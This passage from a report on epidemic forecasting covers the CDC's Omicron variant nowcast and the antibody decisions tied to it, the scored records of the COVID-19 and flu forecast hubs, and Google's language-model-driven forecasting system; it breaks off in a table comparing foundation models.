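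Regional estimates mattered more than the national one and were less reliable. In mid-December the CDC expected Omicron's share to be above the national average in two regions, one of them covering Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska. By New Year's Day that region had the lowest share in the country, at 77.4%. It was also the only region that would still have qualified under the 80% rule, which the government had dropped after two days. In the week of 3 January, when the CDC estimated Omicron's share at 95%, the department allocated about 99,000 courses of the two failing drugs, twice the number of sotrovimab courses.

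The FDA ended the argument on 24 January, when Omicron caused more than 99% of infections, by limiting both drugs to patients who had probably caught a variant the drugs could treat.

### Delta patients without a drug, Omicron patients with a useless one

Withholding the drugs harmed people who had Delta. The CDC estimated at the time that Delta caused 41% of infections in the week ending 25 December, when the country was recording about 207,000 cases a day. That implies some 85,000 Delta cases a day. A week later Delta's share had fallen to 4.6%, but total cases had risen so sharply that there were still perhaps 15,000 to 27,000 Delta cases a day. Only high-risk patients qualified for antibodies, so far fewer people than these totals lost a chance of treatment. Those who did were at greater risk than Omicron patients. A Canadian study that the CDC cited in January found that the risk of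 hospital admission was 54% lower with Omicron than with Delta.

Giving the drugs to Omicron patients did less harm to each person. The FDA cited side effects, including allergic reactions. A useless infusion could also take the place of sotrovimab, the antiviral remdesivir or Pfizer's new pill, which all worked but were scarce or awkward to give. Patients who could get none of these would usually have received no drug otherwise.

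Suppose, for illustration, that the antibodies prevent four hospital admissions for every 100 high-risk patients with Delta and none among patients with Omicron. If 77.5% of infections are Delta, as in the revised estimate for the week ending 18 December, treating 100 high-risk patients without knowing their variant prevents about three admissions. If only 4.6% are Delta, preventing one admission takes around 540 infusions, at a time when nurses were falling ill and wards were filling. Stopping the drugs nationwide was therefore hard to justify before Christmas but easy in the second week of January, when the government was still shipping them.

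The national share would have mattered much less if tests had been better used. Doctors could use the same PCR quirk that may have biased the Nowcast to tell which variant a patient probably had. On 22 December, Wisconsin DHS (2021) told doctors to consider sotrovimab for the highest-risk patients whose results suggested Omicron, and to keep using the other drugs. Clinics without such tests had to rely on local estimates of Omicron's share, which was hard to measure. On 7 January, New Mexico Department of Health's *Update on Omicron and COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) gave a state laboratory estimate of 60%, although the CDC put the surrounding region above 90%. The state advised doctors to stop using both drugs anyway, because it expected Omicron to reach nearly 100% within a week.

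No study appears to have counted the Delta patients who went untreated because of the pause. The available evidence suggests that stocks already in hospitals limited the number. The Miami Herald's *Florida picks another COVID fight with Washington* reported that Florida's hospitals held nearly 10,000 doses of Regeneron's drug and about 4,000 of Lilly's when Ladapo complained of a life-threatening shortage. Many of the state's patients would not have benefited from either drug. In the University of Miami's health system, Omicron made up more than 90% of samples by the second week of December, according to *The clinical effectiveness of REGEN-COV in SARS-CoV-2 infection*. Harm was more likely in New York, where hospitals stopped giving drugs they had, but few of their patients still had Delta by Christmas.

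Adams thought the CDC had been "just a week or two ahead" of events, and O'Connor also said the error was in the timing. The 95% estimate for New Year's Day confirmed that the CDC had the direction right. An estimate that ran a week or two early did little harm to someone deciding whether to wear a mask at Christmas, but it mattered a great deal for the antibodies, because those two weeks were most of the time the drugs had left to be useful.

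### Scoring variant estimates

Variant estimates are unusually easy to check because most of the sequences missing at first arrive within a few weeks. The US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub opened in October 2024 to make such checks routine. Its organisers asked teams for weekly estimates of each main variant's daily share in every state, from about a month before the submission date to ten days after it. They planned to score the submissions about three months later, when nearly all the sequences would be available.

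One of the hub's measures is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated shares and what each sequenced sample turned out to be, so lower scores are better. With only Omicron and Delta in play, and taking the revised 22.5% as the truth, the CDC's estimate of 73.2% would score 0.86. An even split would score 0.50. A baseline model that repeated the previous week's 12.6% would score 0.37, close to the 0.35 that a perfect estimate would get. The baseline would therefore have beaten the Nowcast that week, but it would have done badly two weeks later, when it would have repeated 59% as Omicron reached about 95%. A fair comparison needs many weeks, including fast takeovers and quiet periods.

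The Brier score evaluates only the central estimate, so the hub also assesses uncertainty with the energy score, which is related to the WIS but handles several shares at once. Small samples complicate both scores. If a state sequences eight samples from one day and three are the new variant, the true share could easily be 20% or 60%. The organisers therefore compare the observed counts with the counts a team's estimates would produce in a sample of the same size, so that teams aren't penalised for chance variation in the samples.

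Checking a nowcast against later sequences won't reveal every error. If laboratories keep favouring samples that look like the new variant, as Adams suspected in December 2021, the final counts will have the same bias as the early ones, and a nowcast that shares the bias will score well.

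## The COVID-19 forecast hubs and their calibration record

When the variant hub opened in 2024, epidemic forecasters had been submitting predictions to public archives and having them scored for more than four years. Much of that record comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up with the CDC in April 2020. The hubs kept both good and bad forecasts, so their archives are a better sample of forecasting in general than the pandemic's notorious forecasts, which people remember for being wrong.

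### A week at the US hub

Teams submitted their forecasts on Sunday or before a deadline on Monday. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the format as a plain data file in which each row held one number, called a quantile, for one place, one date and one probability. For deaths, a team could supply 23 quantiles for each place and date. The 97.5% quantile is the value that the team thinks the outcome has a 97.5% chance of not exceeding, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% prediction interval. Case forecasts had at most seven quantiles to keep the amount of data manageable, because teams could submit them for more than 3,000 counties.

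The hub defined every target in advance. For example, a "one week ahead" forecast of deaths submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 was a forecast of how much the total death count would rise from Saturday 10 October to Saturday 17 October.

Software then checked each file and rejected forecasts that arrived more than two days after the date the team had put on them, as well as files with the wrong dates or quantiles. The US hub did not reject forecasts for implausible numbers or exclude teams for lacking credentials. Each accepted file stayed in the archive with a time stamp. A team that found a bug could replace its forecast if it stated that it had used only data available at the time of the original, and the old version remained accessible.

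The hub judged forecasts of cases and deaths against the counts that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments. It also kept the old versions of those counts, because health departments sometimes revised them heavily.

Each week the hub combined the submissions into an ensemble. For most of the period it took the median of all eligible models at each quantile. If five models gave 97.5% quantiles of 150, 160, 170, 200 and 900 deaths, the ensemble's would be 170. The CDC published the forecasts on its website, and its director occasionally used them in briefings. By May 2022 the archive held about 92 million predictions from 110 models.

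These rules would have prevented several of the earlier disputes. The teams that forecast New York's deaths in spring 2020 had trained their models on three different death counts. Vallance's October 2020 chart showed a model run that had already been replaced by a lower estimate. India's modellers have given two accounts of the peak they forecast on 2 April 2021. At the hub, anyone could look up which death count applied, what a team had forecast and when.

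The hub also asked for unconditional forecasts, so a team could not defend an inaccurate forecast, as IHME's supporters had, by saying that governors had eased restrictions sooner than it assumed. Most teams still made assumptions about policy and behaviour, but the hub scored their forecasts against what happened.

### Death forecasts held up for about a month

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They compared the 28 models, including the hub's ensemble and baseline, that submitted complete forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. The scores below cover forecasts one to four weeks ahead for the fifty states.

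| Model | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| University of Massachusetts, the best single model | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| IHME | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| University of California, Los Angeles | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, the best result of any model. Its coverage was close to the nominal levels, though a little low for the 95% intervals. The baseline had almost the same coverage. The ensemble had less error because its intervals were narrower and closer to the eventual count, which coverage alone doesn't measure.

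Of the 28 models, 18 beat the baseline, which repeated the previous week's number. An agency that had chosen one team's model by reputation would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of picking one that did no better than the baseline. IHME's model, which by then included transmission, beat the baseline comfortably, but its 95% intervals missed two outcomes in five. Its central estimates had improved since the spring of 2020, but its intervals were still too narrow.

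Forecasts made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. Only two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. (The paper's abstract gives three to five times.) Most of the extra error came from outcomes higher than the forecast, so these models had not allowed enough for another wave. However, more models had a better average score than the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11), because the baseline assumes no change, which becomes less realistic over longer periods.

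The averages also include many quiet weeks. The ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. During selected waves in Florida and North Dakota, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues chose these waves afterwards, and they warn against ranking models on such weeks alone. A model that predicts a dramatic turn every week would do well in a test made up only of dramatic turns. The results are good evidence that the ensemble was less reliable in a surge, but they don't show which model an official should have trusted instead.

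### Case forecasts failed when cases were rising

Good case forecasts would be more useful than good death forecasts, because people test positive well before any of them die. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021, most of them for counties. These forecasts performed much worse than the death forecasts. Only seven teams' models beat the baseline at the state level. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical level, and coverage of the 95% intervals was as low as 23%.

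The forecasts did worst when cases were rising fast. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble often gave some probability to an increase but underestimated its speed. In November 2020, even its 95% intervals for the following week contained the reported number in fewer than half of the states and territories. The baseline, which forecast no change, beat many models in these phases because its intervals were wide enough to include some change.

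Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases rise first. If one in a hundred people with a reported case died about three weeks later, a state with 10,000 new cases this week could expect about 100 deaths in three weeks, whatever policies it adopted in the meantime. Cases have no comparable early signal. Researchers have tried internet searches, medical claims, surveys and wastewater, with modest or mixed results. Poor data don't seem to be the main reason cases are harder to forecast, since leaving out revised and anomalous counts hardly changed the findings.

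In September 2021 the hub dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead and hospital forecasts more than 14 days ahead from its main ensemble because they had proved unreliable. On 22 December 2021, two days after publishing its 73% estimate of Omicron's share, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. The last set it had posted had the worst scores on record. In most places the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

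The CDC was right to withdraw the forecasts, but it was slow. It acted 13 months after coverage collapsed in November 2020, although its evaluators had been checking coverage in real time. Meanwhile the forecasts appeared on government web pages, and county forecasts had informed the choice of sites for vaccine trials. Still, the CDC publicly stopped using a forecast because of its measured performance, which none of the governments in the earlier episodes had done.

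### Europe, Germany and Poland

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control funded, copied the American format for 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble beat 91% of the individual models' scores for deaths and 83% for cases. The median relative WIS was 1.04 for individual models, slightly worse than the baseline, and 0.71 for the ensemble.

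In Europe, as in the United States, death forecasts held up better than case forecasts at longer horizons. The ensemble's relative WIS for deaths rose from 0.69 one week ahead to 0.76 four weeks ahead, and its 95% intervals stayed well calibrated throughout. For cases, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.90, and the intervals were calibrated only for the first week. Sherratt and colleagues advise giving more weight to death forecasts than to case forecasts beyond two weeks. Their test was slightly lenient because they removed forecasts made around any count that later changed by more than 5%, whereas officials had to use those forecasts without knowing that the count was wrong.

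The German and Polish hub ran the strictest test. Its organisers deposited their evaluation plan in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) covers ten weeks of forecasts from 13 teams as the second wave arrived. Most models were overconfident. Several beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but almost none beat it by a meaningful margin for cases beyond one or two weeks.

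Germany's partial lockdown and new testing rules flattened the case curve in early November 2020, and most models forecast too many cases because they adjusted only after the change appeared in the data. One forecast that adapted quickly averaged predictions that experts and non-experts had entered on a website, and these people could take the news into account. In December, most models forecast too few German deaths because they did not account for age. Total cases had levelled off, but cases among the oldest people were still rising.

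The ensemble performed well but, unlike in the United States, did not clearly beat the best single models. Ten weeks is a short time to separate skill from luck, and the organisers describe their conclusions as preliminary.

### Why the simple median held up

An untrained ensemble gives every model the same weight, while a trained one gives more weight to models that have done well recently or leaves out the poor ones. The hubs tested at length whether training improves forecasts.

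The hubs first had to deal with forecasts that were wrong by orders of magnitude, which teams sometimes submitted because of a software error or a strange entry in the data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of old deaths as if they were new, and some models projected the spike forward. In the earlier example of five models, a single forecast of 900 raises the mean of the 97.5% quantiles to 316, almost twice the median of 170. The US hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and the European hub did the same a year later. Sherratt and colleagues later compared four ways of combining the European forecasts, measuring each method's error relative to the baseline.

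| Ensemble | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.84 |
| Mean, weighted by past scores | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Median, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Median, weighted by past scores | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Weighting greatly improved the mean ensemble for deaths because it reduced the influence of models with a record of wildly inaccurate forecasts, but it did not improve the median ensemble.

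Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, ran the American experiments. Their preferred method gave model m the weight

w_m = exp(−θ · rWIS_m) / Σ exp(−θ · rWIS_j)

where rWIS is the model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and the sum runs over all the models in the ensemble. If θ is zero, every model counts equally. The larger θ is, the more the best models dominate. With θ at 5, three models with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 get weights of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the recent past, and they used only the ten best models.

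Up to the spring of 2021, this trained ensemble beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then fixed their methods on 3 May 2021 and followed the results until March 2022. Over that period, the trained ensemble still did better for deaths but did worse for cases. Without this second test, the hub would have had good reason to adopt the trained ensemble for cases too.

Past scores were a useful guide to weighting models for deaths because a couple of models were consistently good. For cases, the best model had stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, and none of its successors remained the best for long. In July 2021 a single model forecast the rapid growth of the Delta wave and had by far the best scores, so the trained ensemble gave it more weight. The model then forecast continued growth as the wave began to subside, and within weeks it had the worst scores.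 Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. The best weights would have had to change almost as fast as the epidemic, and the scores needed to set them always arrived too late.

The hub therefore kept the plain median for cases and in November 2021 adopted a trained ensemble for deaths. With few models, the median can produce oddly shaped forecasts, such as one for Polish cases in November 2020 that put a quarter of the probability into a very narrow range. It also cannot correct an error that most models share. If nearly all of them underestimate a surge, the median will too, as happened with the American case forecasts.

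### Scenarios that new variants overturned

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020 and aimed to project further ahead. Most of its rounds combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant, into four scenarios. Between four and nine teams, mostly using mechanistic models, projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. The first section described how the evaluators separated the assumptions from the models. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues), an earlier version of that evaluation, reports that new variants caused major departures from the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds the hub released. On average, five weeks passed between defining the scenarios and publishing the projections. Omicron emerged during one of these gaps, and the hub cancelled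 that round.

Even in the weeks when the assumptions were close to reality, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of case outcomes, with similar figures for admissions and deaths. Howerton and colleagues call this near the target, although the intervals missed about four times as many outcomes as they should have. Single models' intervals typically contained about 40%. The ensemble's median got the direction of the epidemic right only 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among up, flat and down. It identified 24% of the increases, which hospitals most need to know about.

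The projections for the Delta wave missed its size and timing and scored worse than in any other period, even though the scenarios covered the variant's true transmissibility. They did show that a resurgence was likely. The projections from the two Omicron rounds performed much better, partly because they used early data from South Africa. Their scenarios included a range of severity that matched later studies, whereas the London modellers who advised British ministers had assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta.

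After Omicron, the hub's scenarios regularly included the possible arrival of a variant that escapes immunity, and the evaluators judged that these scenarios stayed plausible to the end of each round. One round still scored badly on every measure because the models differed sharply on how immunity fades.

### The claim that forecasting failed

In their 2020 paper *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that epidemic forecasting had a dubious record and that the pandemic had made its failures more prominent. Cripps and Tanner had worked on both audits of IHME's death forecasts, and Ioannidis on the New York one. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that were too sensitive to small changes, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. They expected forecasting to continue, and recommended that modellers publish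 full probability distributions instead of single numbers and keep checking their models against outcomes. They also argued that governments basing drastic measures on forecasts should weigh the harms of the measures as well as those of the disease.

The hub's record on deaths contradicts the title. Over 18 months, in every state and up to four weeks ahead, the ensemble had much less error than the baseline, and its prediction intervals contained the actual number of deaths nearly as often as intended. That is an achievement for a new disease, although the baseline, which assumes no change, is easy to beat.

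The title is close to accurate for case forecasts. They broke down in the growth phases of three successive waves, when an early warning would have been most useful, and combining them with the best available method did not help enough. Even if the forecasts were adequate in calmer periods, few people need them then.

The hub's record is less informative about the forecasts that Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner mainly criticized, which came from single models in the first months of 2020. The hub opened after governments had ordered their first lockdowns, so its later success in forecasting deaths does not show that the projections behind those orders were sound. If anything, its long-range results support the critics. The few teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead did not allow enough for new waves, and the scenario projections stayed accurate only until the next unexpected variant.

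The hub also adopted much of what the critics asked for. Teams submitted probability distributions, evaluators checked them continually, and the public archive made it hard to report only the successes. The broad claim is wrong, but many of the complaints behind it were right. The forecasts that did well came from a system that addressed some of those complaints. The critics also wanted decision-makers to weigh harms on both sides, but a hub doesn't measure whether they do.

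### Who answers to whom

A hub makes it much easier for a forum, in Bovens's sense, to question modellers, because their forecasts are already on file. But the American evaluations were not independent. Hub coordinators, CDC staff and members of the contributing teams wrote them together, and the best single model for deaths came from the hub's own university. Nothing suggests that this biased the scores, which anyone can recalculate from the public files. Registering the evaluation plan in advance, as the German and Polish organisers did, is a further safeguard that takes little effort.

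The hub recorded little about how teams made their forecasts. It stored no code, and the one required description of a team's method was limited to 200 characters. Lopez and colleagues could not explain why the most accurate case forecaster did so well. Its team had described it as a combination of three machine learning models with weights "chosen by hand each week". Teams also changed their methods during the pandemic and did not always record the changes. The consequences for a team with bad scores were mild. It ranked low in a paper a year or more later, but its forecasts counted as much as the best team's in the hub's plain median.

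No hub scored the decisions people made with its forecasts. If two regions receive the same forecast, with the one-in-four chance of a bed shortage from the ward example, one might open the extra ward while managers in the other look only at the median and leave it closed. The forecast gets the same WIS in both regions, whether or not anyone dies waiting for a bed. The archive records who made each forecast and when, but not who used it, which threshold they applied or what else they considered.

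Howerton and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own evaluation, which did not assess, for example, whether planners who prepared for the most pessimistic projection would have set aside too much or too little. The gap is hardest to close for the projections that mattered most. Two rounds directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. The value of that advice depended on the difference between outcomes with and without the wider recommendation, and only one of the two could be observed.

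## Machine learning against mechanistic models in flu and COVID-19 forecasting

The hubs' archives can also help settle arguments about method, because teams with mechanistic, statistical and machine learning models forecast the same numbers in the same weeks. Flu has the longest record. Before the hubs, Google made the best-known attempt to track flu by computer.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. The CDC already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat), but its figures arrived one to two weeks late, whereas Google could count searches within a day.

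Google's engineers took the 50 million most common American searches and tested how closely each one's share of all searches had followed the CDC's past figures. The best 45 together gave the closest match. One equation then turned the combined share of those searches, Q, into an estimate of the share of doctor visits, I:

logit(I) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, the same quantity that the CDC's variant model extended along a straight line. Flu Trends was a nowcast from a very simple statistical model. Only the automatic choice among 50 million candidate searches resembled machine learning, and this choice was the model's weak point. With so many candidates and only a few years of weekly flu figures, some searches will match the figures by chance, or because they are also popular in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by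 hand.

Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season, and Google revised it. In a 2014 article in *Science*, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues reported that its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Around the peak of the 2012–13 flu season, the estimates were about double the CDC's figure. News coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu, and Google had also changed its search engine in ways that prompted more health searches.

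Lazer and colleagues also showed that the CDC's figures, although weeks old, gave a better estimate than Flu Trends, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. Anyone could have run that comparison from the first season, and every hub now uses it as the baseline test. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Ten seasons of FluSight

The CDC's FluSight challenge began in the 2013–14 season, while Flu Trends was still running, and has taken place every year since except 2020–21, when there was little flu. Until 2020, teams forecast the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Since 2021–22 they have forecast hospital admissions, which are more useful for planning beds but have a much shorter history.

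*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of submissions, up to 2024–25, by type of model. In the seasons when teams forecast doctor visits, statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine learning models. In the seasons when they forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the types, and no type did best over the whole decade. Ensembles did better overall, and the CDC's own ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

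Accuracy also rose with the number of years a team had taken part, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may learn from being scored, or the weak ones may drop out. Either way, comparing machine learning with other types of model mixes the effect of the method with the skill of the people using it.

One way to reduce that problem is to have the same researchers run every model on the same data. In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) did this for reported cases in six large American states between March 2020 and March 2021. Every Sunday, each model used the previous two months of data to forecast the next two weeks.

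Two of the five models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, were mechanistic. Both use the renewal equation, which sets today's expected infections equal to a reproduction number multiplied by a weighted sum of infections on earlier days. The weights reflect how long an infected person usually takes to infect others, about four days on average for the early virus. If 100 people a day catch the virus and each infects 1.2 others, about 120 a day will catch it four days later and 144 four days after that.

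The other three were time-series models that did not model transmission. SARIMA extends recent changes after adjusting for the day of the week, and Prophet fits a trend line whose slope can change. A Gaussian process assumes that days close together have similar counts and estimates from the data how much the counts vary.

The Gaussian process had the best average score in all six states. Its lead was small, and its two-week-ahead forecasts were not significantly better than those from SARIMA or EpiEstim. The Gaussian process and EpiNow2 had good interval coverage because their intervals were wide. The intervals of the other three models were too narrow.

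The ranking changed when Banholzer and colleagues tested which models could foresee a sharp rise, defined as an increase of at least 25% in a week. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability of a sharp rise to a week that had one than to a week that did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Prophet, which had the worst average score, did best on this measure, with 82% one week ahead and 78% two weeks ahead. EpiNow2 did worst, with 73% and 66%. A hospital that mostly needs warning of a surge might reasonably prefer Prophet.

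Banholzer and colleagues concluded that knowledge of how a disease spreads did not improve short-term forecasts. They did not extend this conclusion to other uses, and said mechanistic models remain important for questions about vaccination and new variants.

### How boosted trees forecast a state's admissions

A family of boosted-tree models from the University of Massachusetts Amherst is among the strongest machine learning entries at the hubs. Flusion, which averages two such models with a statistical one, ranked first in FluSight's 2023–24 season. Its designers attributed most of its success to training the trees on data from many places and several sources at once.

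Hospitals had reported flu admissions nationally for only a few seasons, which is very little for a flexible model to learn from. The Massachusetts team therefore first added two older records, the share of doctor visits due to flu and the flu admission rates at a selected group of hospitals. Each combination of place, week and data source became a row in one large table.

The numbers then need a common scale, or California's would far outweigh Wyoming's. If a state admitted 100 flu patients last week and its weekly count in a bad season is about 400, dividing the first number by the second gives a scaled value of 0.25. Each row also includes other information that might help, such as the values from the last few weeks, how steeply they are rising, and the number of weeks until or since Christmas.

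The trees learn to predict the change from the latest value, separately for each quantile the hub requests. They are trained with a penalty that leads them to predict a quantile instead of an average. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 times the gap when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.1 times the gap when it is below. If the model predicts a rise of 0.20, the penalty is 0.09 when the actual rise is 0.30 and 0.01 when it is 0.10. The average penalty is therefore lowest when about nine in ten outcomes fall below the prediction.

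The first tree sorts past weeks into groups, such as those with a steep rise more than two weeks before Christmas, and makes one prediction for each group. Later trees correct these predictions in small steps. If the final median prediction is a rise of 0.05, the state's value goes from 0.25 to 0.30, and the model forecasts 120 admissions.

Averaged over all the quantiles, the penalty equals the weighted interval score (WIS) up to a constant factor, so the trees train on nearly the same score that the hub uses to evaluate them. The trees don't model how infection spreads, and they have no parameter for a school closure or a new vaccine. They can only predict changes similar to those in their training data.

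### The 2025–26 season

For the 2025–26 season, FluSight collected weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for the country, each state and Washington, D.C., from 22 November to 20 May. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams submitted 53 models. The evaluation scored the 39 models that met its requirements, which included submitting at least 75% of the forecasts.

Ten models that had contributed to the ensemble were not ranked because they supplied too few forecasts, including models from the CDC's own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and California's health department. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists both as contributors to that week's published forecasts. Requiring a minimum number of forecasts keeps teams from improving their rank by skipping difficult weeks, but it also leaves some of what the public saw out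 of the evaluation.

The CDC's ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models by relative weighted interval score, the main measure. It was one of 12 models that beat the baseline, which assumes no change, in every jurisdiction. The other 27 failed to do so in at least one, so a state health department that chose a model for its good national average could have got worse forecasts than the baseline's.

Google's model ranked first, as Google announced the same day in Shamsi (2026), *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. A median ensemble of dozens of models gives the best one no more weight than the others, which is partly why an ensemble can lose to its best member. But nobody could have known in November which model would win, and the ensemble's record over the previous decade gave agencies good reason to rely on it.

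The season was moderate by the CDC's preliminary measure. Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked nationally at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. Neither the 50% nor the 95% intervals of the ensemble's national forecasts captured either of the two most important changes, the increases of late December and the decreases of mid-January.

A miss at the national level is worse for planners than it sounds. When the national total falls outside its prediction interval, many states are likely to fall outside theirs in the same direction and the same week, so a hospital system short of beds may be unable to borrow from a neighbour. If states' epidemics were independent, their forecast errors would partly cancel out.

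A model that ranks first over a season may still forecast poorly around the peak. The CDC found that forecast performance generally declined when flu trends were changing quickly, and it said the same of ensemble forecasts across infectious diseases.

### How Google's system writes forecasting code

The winning model came from Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system in which a language model writes scientific programs and a search procedure selects which of them to develop. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) described ERA, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

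The researchers give the language model a description of the task, the data and the score to improve, which for epidemics is the weighted interval score (WIS). The language model writes a Python program, and the system runs it in an isolated environment and scores its forecasts. The language model then receives an existing program with its score and writes a changed version. Progress usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

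Always modifying the best program so far would be a poor strategy, because it may be a dead end. The system therefore gives every program a priority:

priority = rank score + (1/n) · √N / (1 + V)

Here n is the number of programs so far, V is the number of times the system has built on this program or its descendants, starting from 1, and N is the sum of V over all programs. In this example, the rank score runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, n is 100, and N is 400. If the best program has a V of 19, its priority is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. A slightly worse program with a rank score of 0.95 that the system hasn't built on yet has a V of 1 and a priority of 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, so the system works on it next.

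With all five language models that Aygün and colleagues tried on a flu forecasting task, the search did better than asking for many independent programs and keeping the best. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the search lowered the WIS from 106.6 to 93.1. The choice of language model mattered about as much, since the same search with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72.7.

The system can also start from other people's ideas. Aygün and colleagues gave it short public descriptions of eight models from the COVID-19 hub. Its versions beat six of the originals, and the two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used. The researchers then had it combine pairs of these models into 26 hybrids, 11 of which beat both of the models they combined. Further ideas came from two Google research tools.

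Fourteen strategies beat the hub's official ensemble. The successful hybrids most often included two simple models, one that forecasts from the historical average for the time of year and one that extends recent trends. Some good hybrids paired a trend model with a mechanistic one, and others used a seasonal average to steady the boosted trees. Parts of both machine learning and mechanistic models repeatedly proved useful in the search, so the results fit badly with treating the two as competitors.

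The figure of 14 comes from a short test, which covered forecasts from three dates, each for four weeks and 52 places. If the dates were consecutive, those 624 forecasts concern only six different weeks of one epidemic. The researchers tried at least 34 strategies. If all of them had been exactly as good as the ensemble, about half would have beaten it by luck in such a short test. The result shows that the system can write competitive forecasting programs, but not that 14 of them were better than the ensemble.

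Aygün and colleagues also ran a longer test over the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. For each period, the system used the previous six weeks of data to choose a program, then forecast the following weeks. Its average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub ensemble. This is stronger evidence, but the researchers ran the test after the fact.

The 2025–26 flu season was a much harder test because, for six months, Google and its competitors submitted forecasts to the CDC's system before the outcomes were known. Google Research (2026) presented this as a step from benchmarks to real applications. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts also had the best season-average accuracy for COVID-19 and for RSV, another respiratory virus. The CDC's own evaluation later confirmed Google's lead for flu.

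Dorfman and Brenner list Nicholas Reich among the leaders of the forecasting work. Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts ran the US COVID-19 hub, so an organiser of forecasting contests is now also helping a leading contestant. This overlap gives no reason to doubt the flu season result, because the CDC scored it.

The model that forecasts best in one season may not do so in the next. Weighting hub models by past scores ran into this problem with COVID-19 cases, because the best models kept changing. Google's system may be less vulnerable to such changes than a fixed model if it keeps searching for new programs as data arrive, but a search guided by recent scores can also follow a trend too far.

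### Pretrained models and language models

Foundation models are trained on large collections of other data before they are applied to a disease. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, tested whether this training helps forecast flu. They compared 17 neural network models, along with variants and the statistical model ARIMA, on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, using about twenty years of weekly data on flu-like illness in ten American regions.

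The table gives the mean squared error for some of them, so lower is better and large errors count heavily.

| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a statistical model | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos (T5-base), which treats numbers like words | 0.151 | 1.247 |
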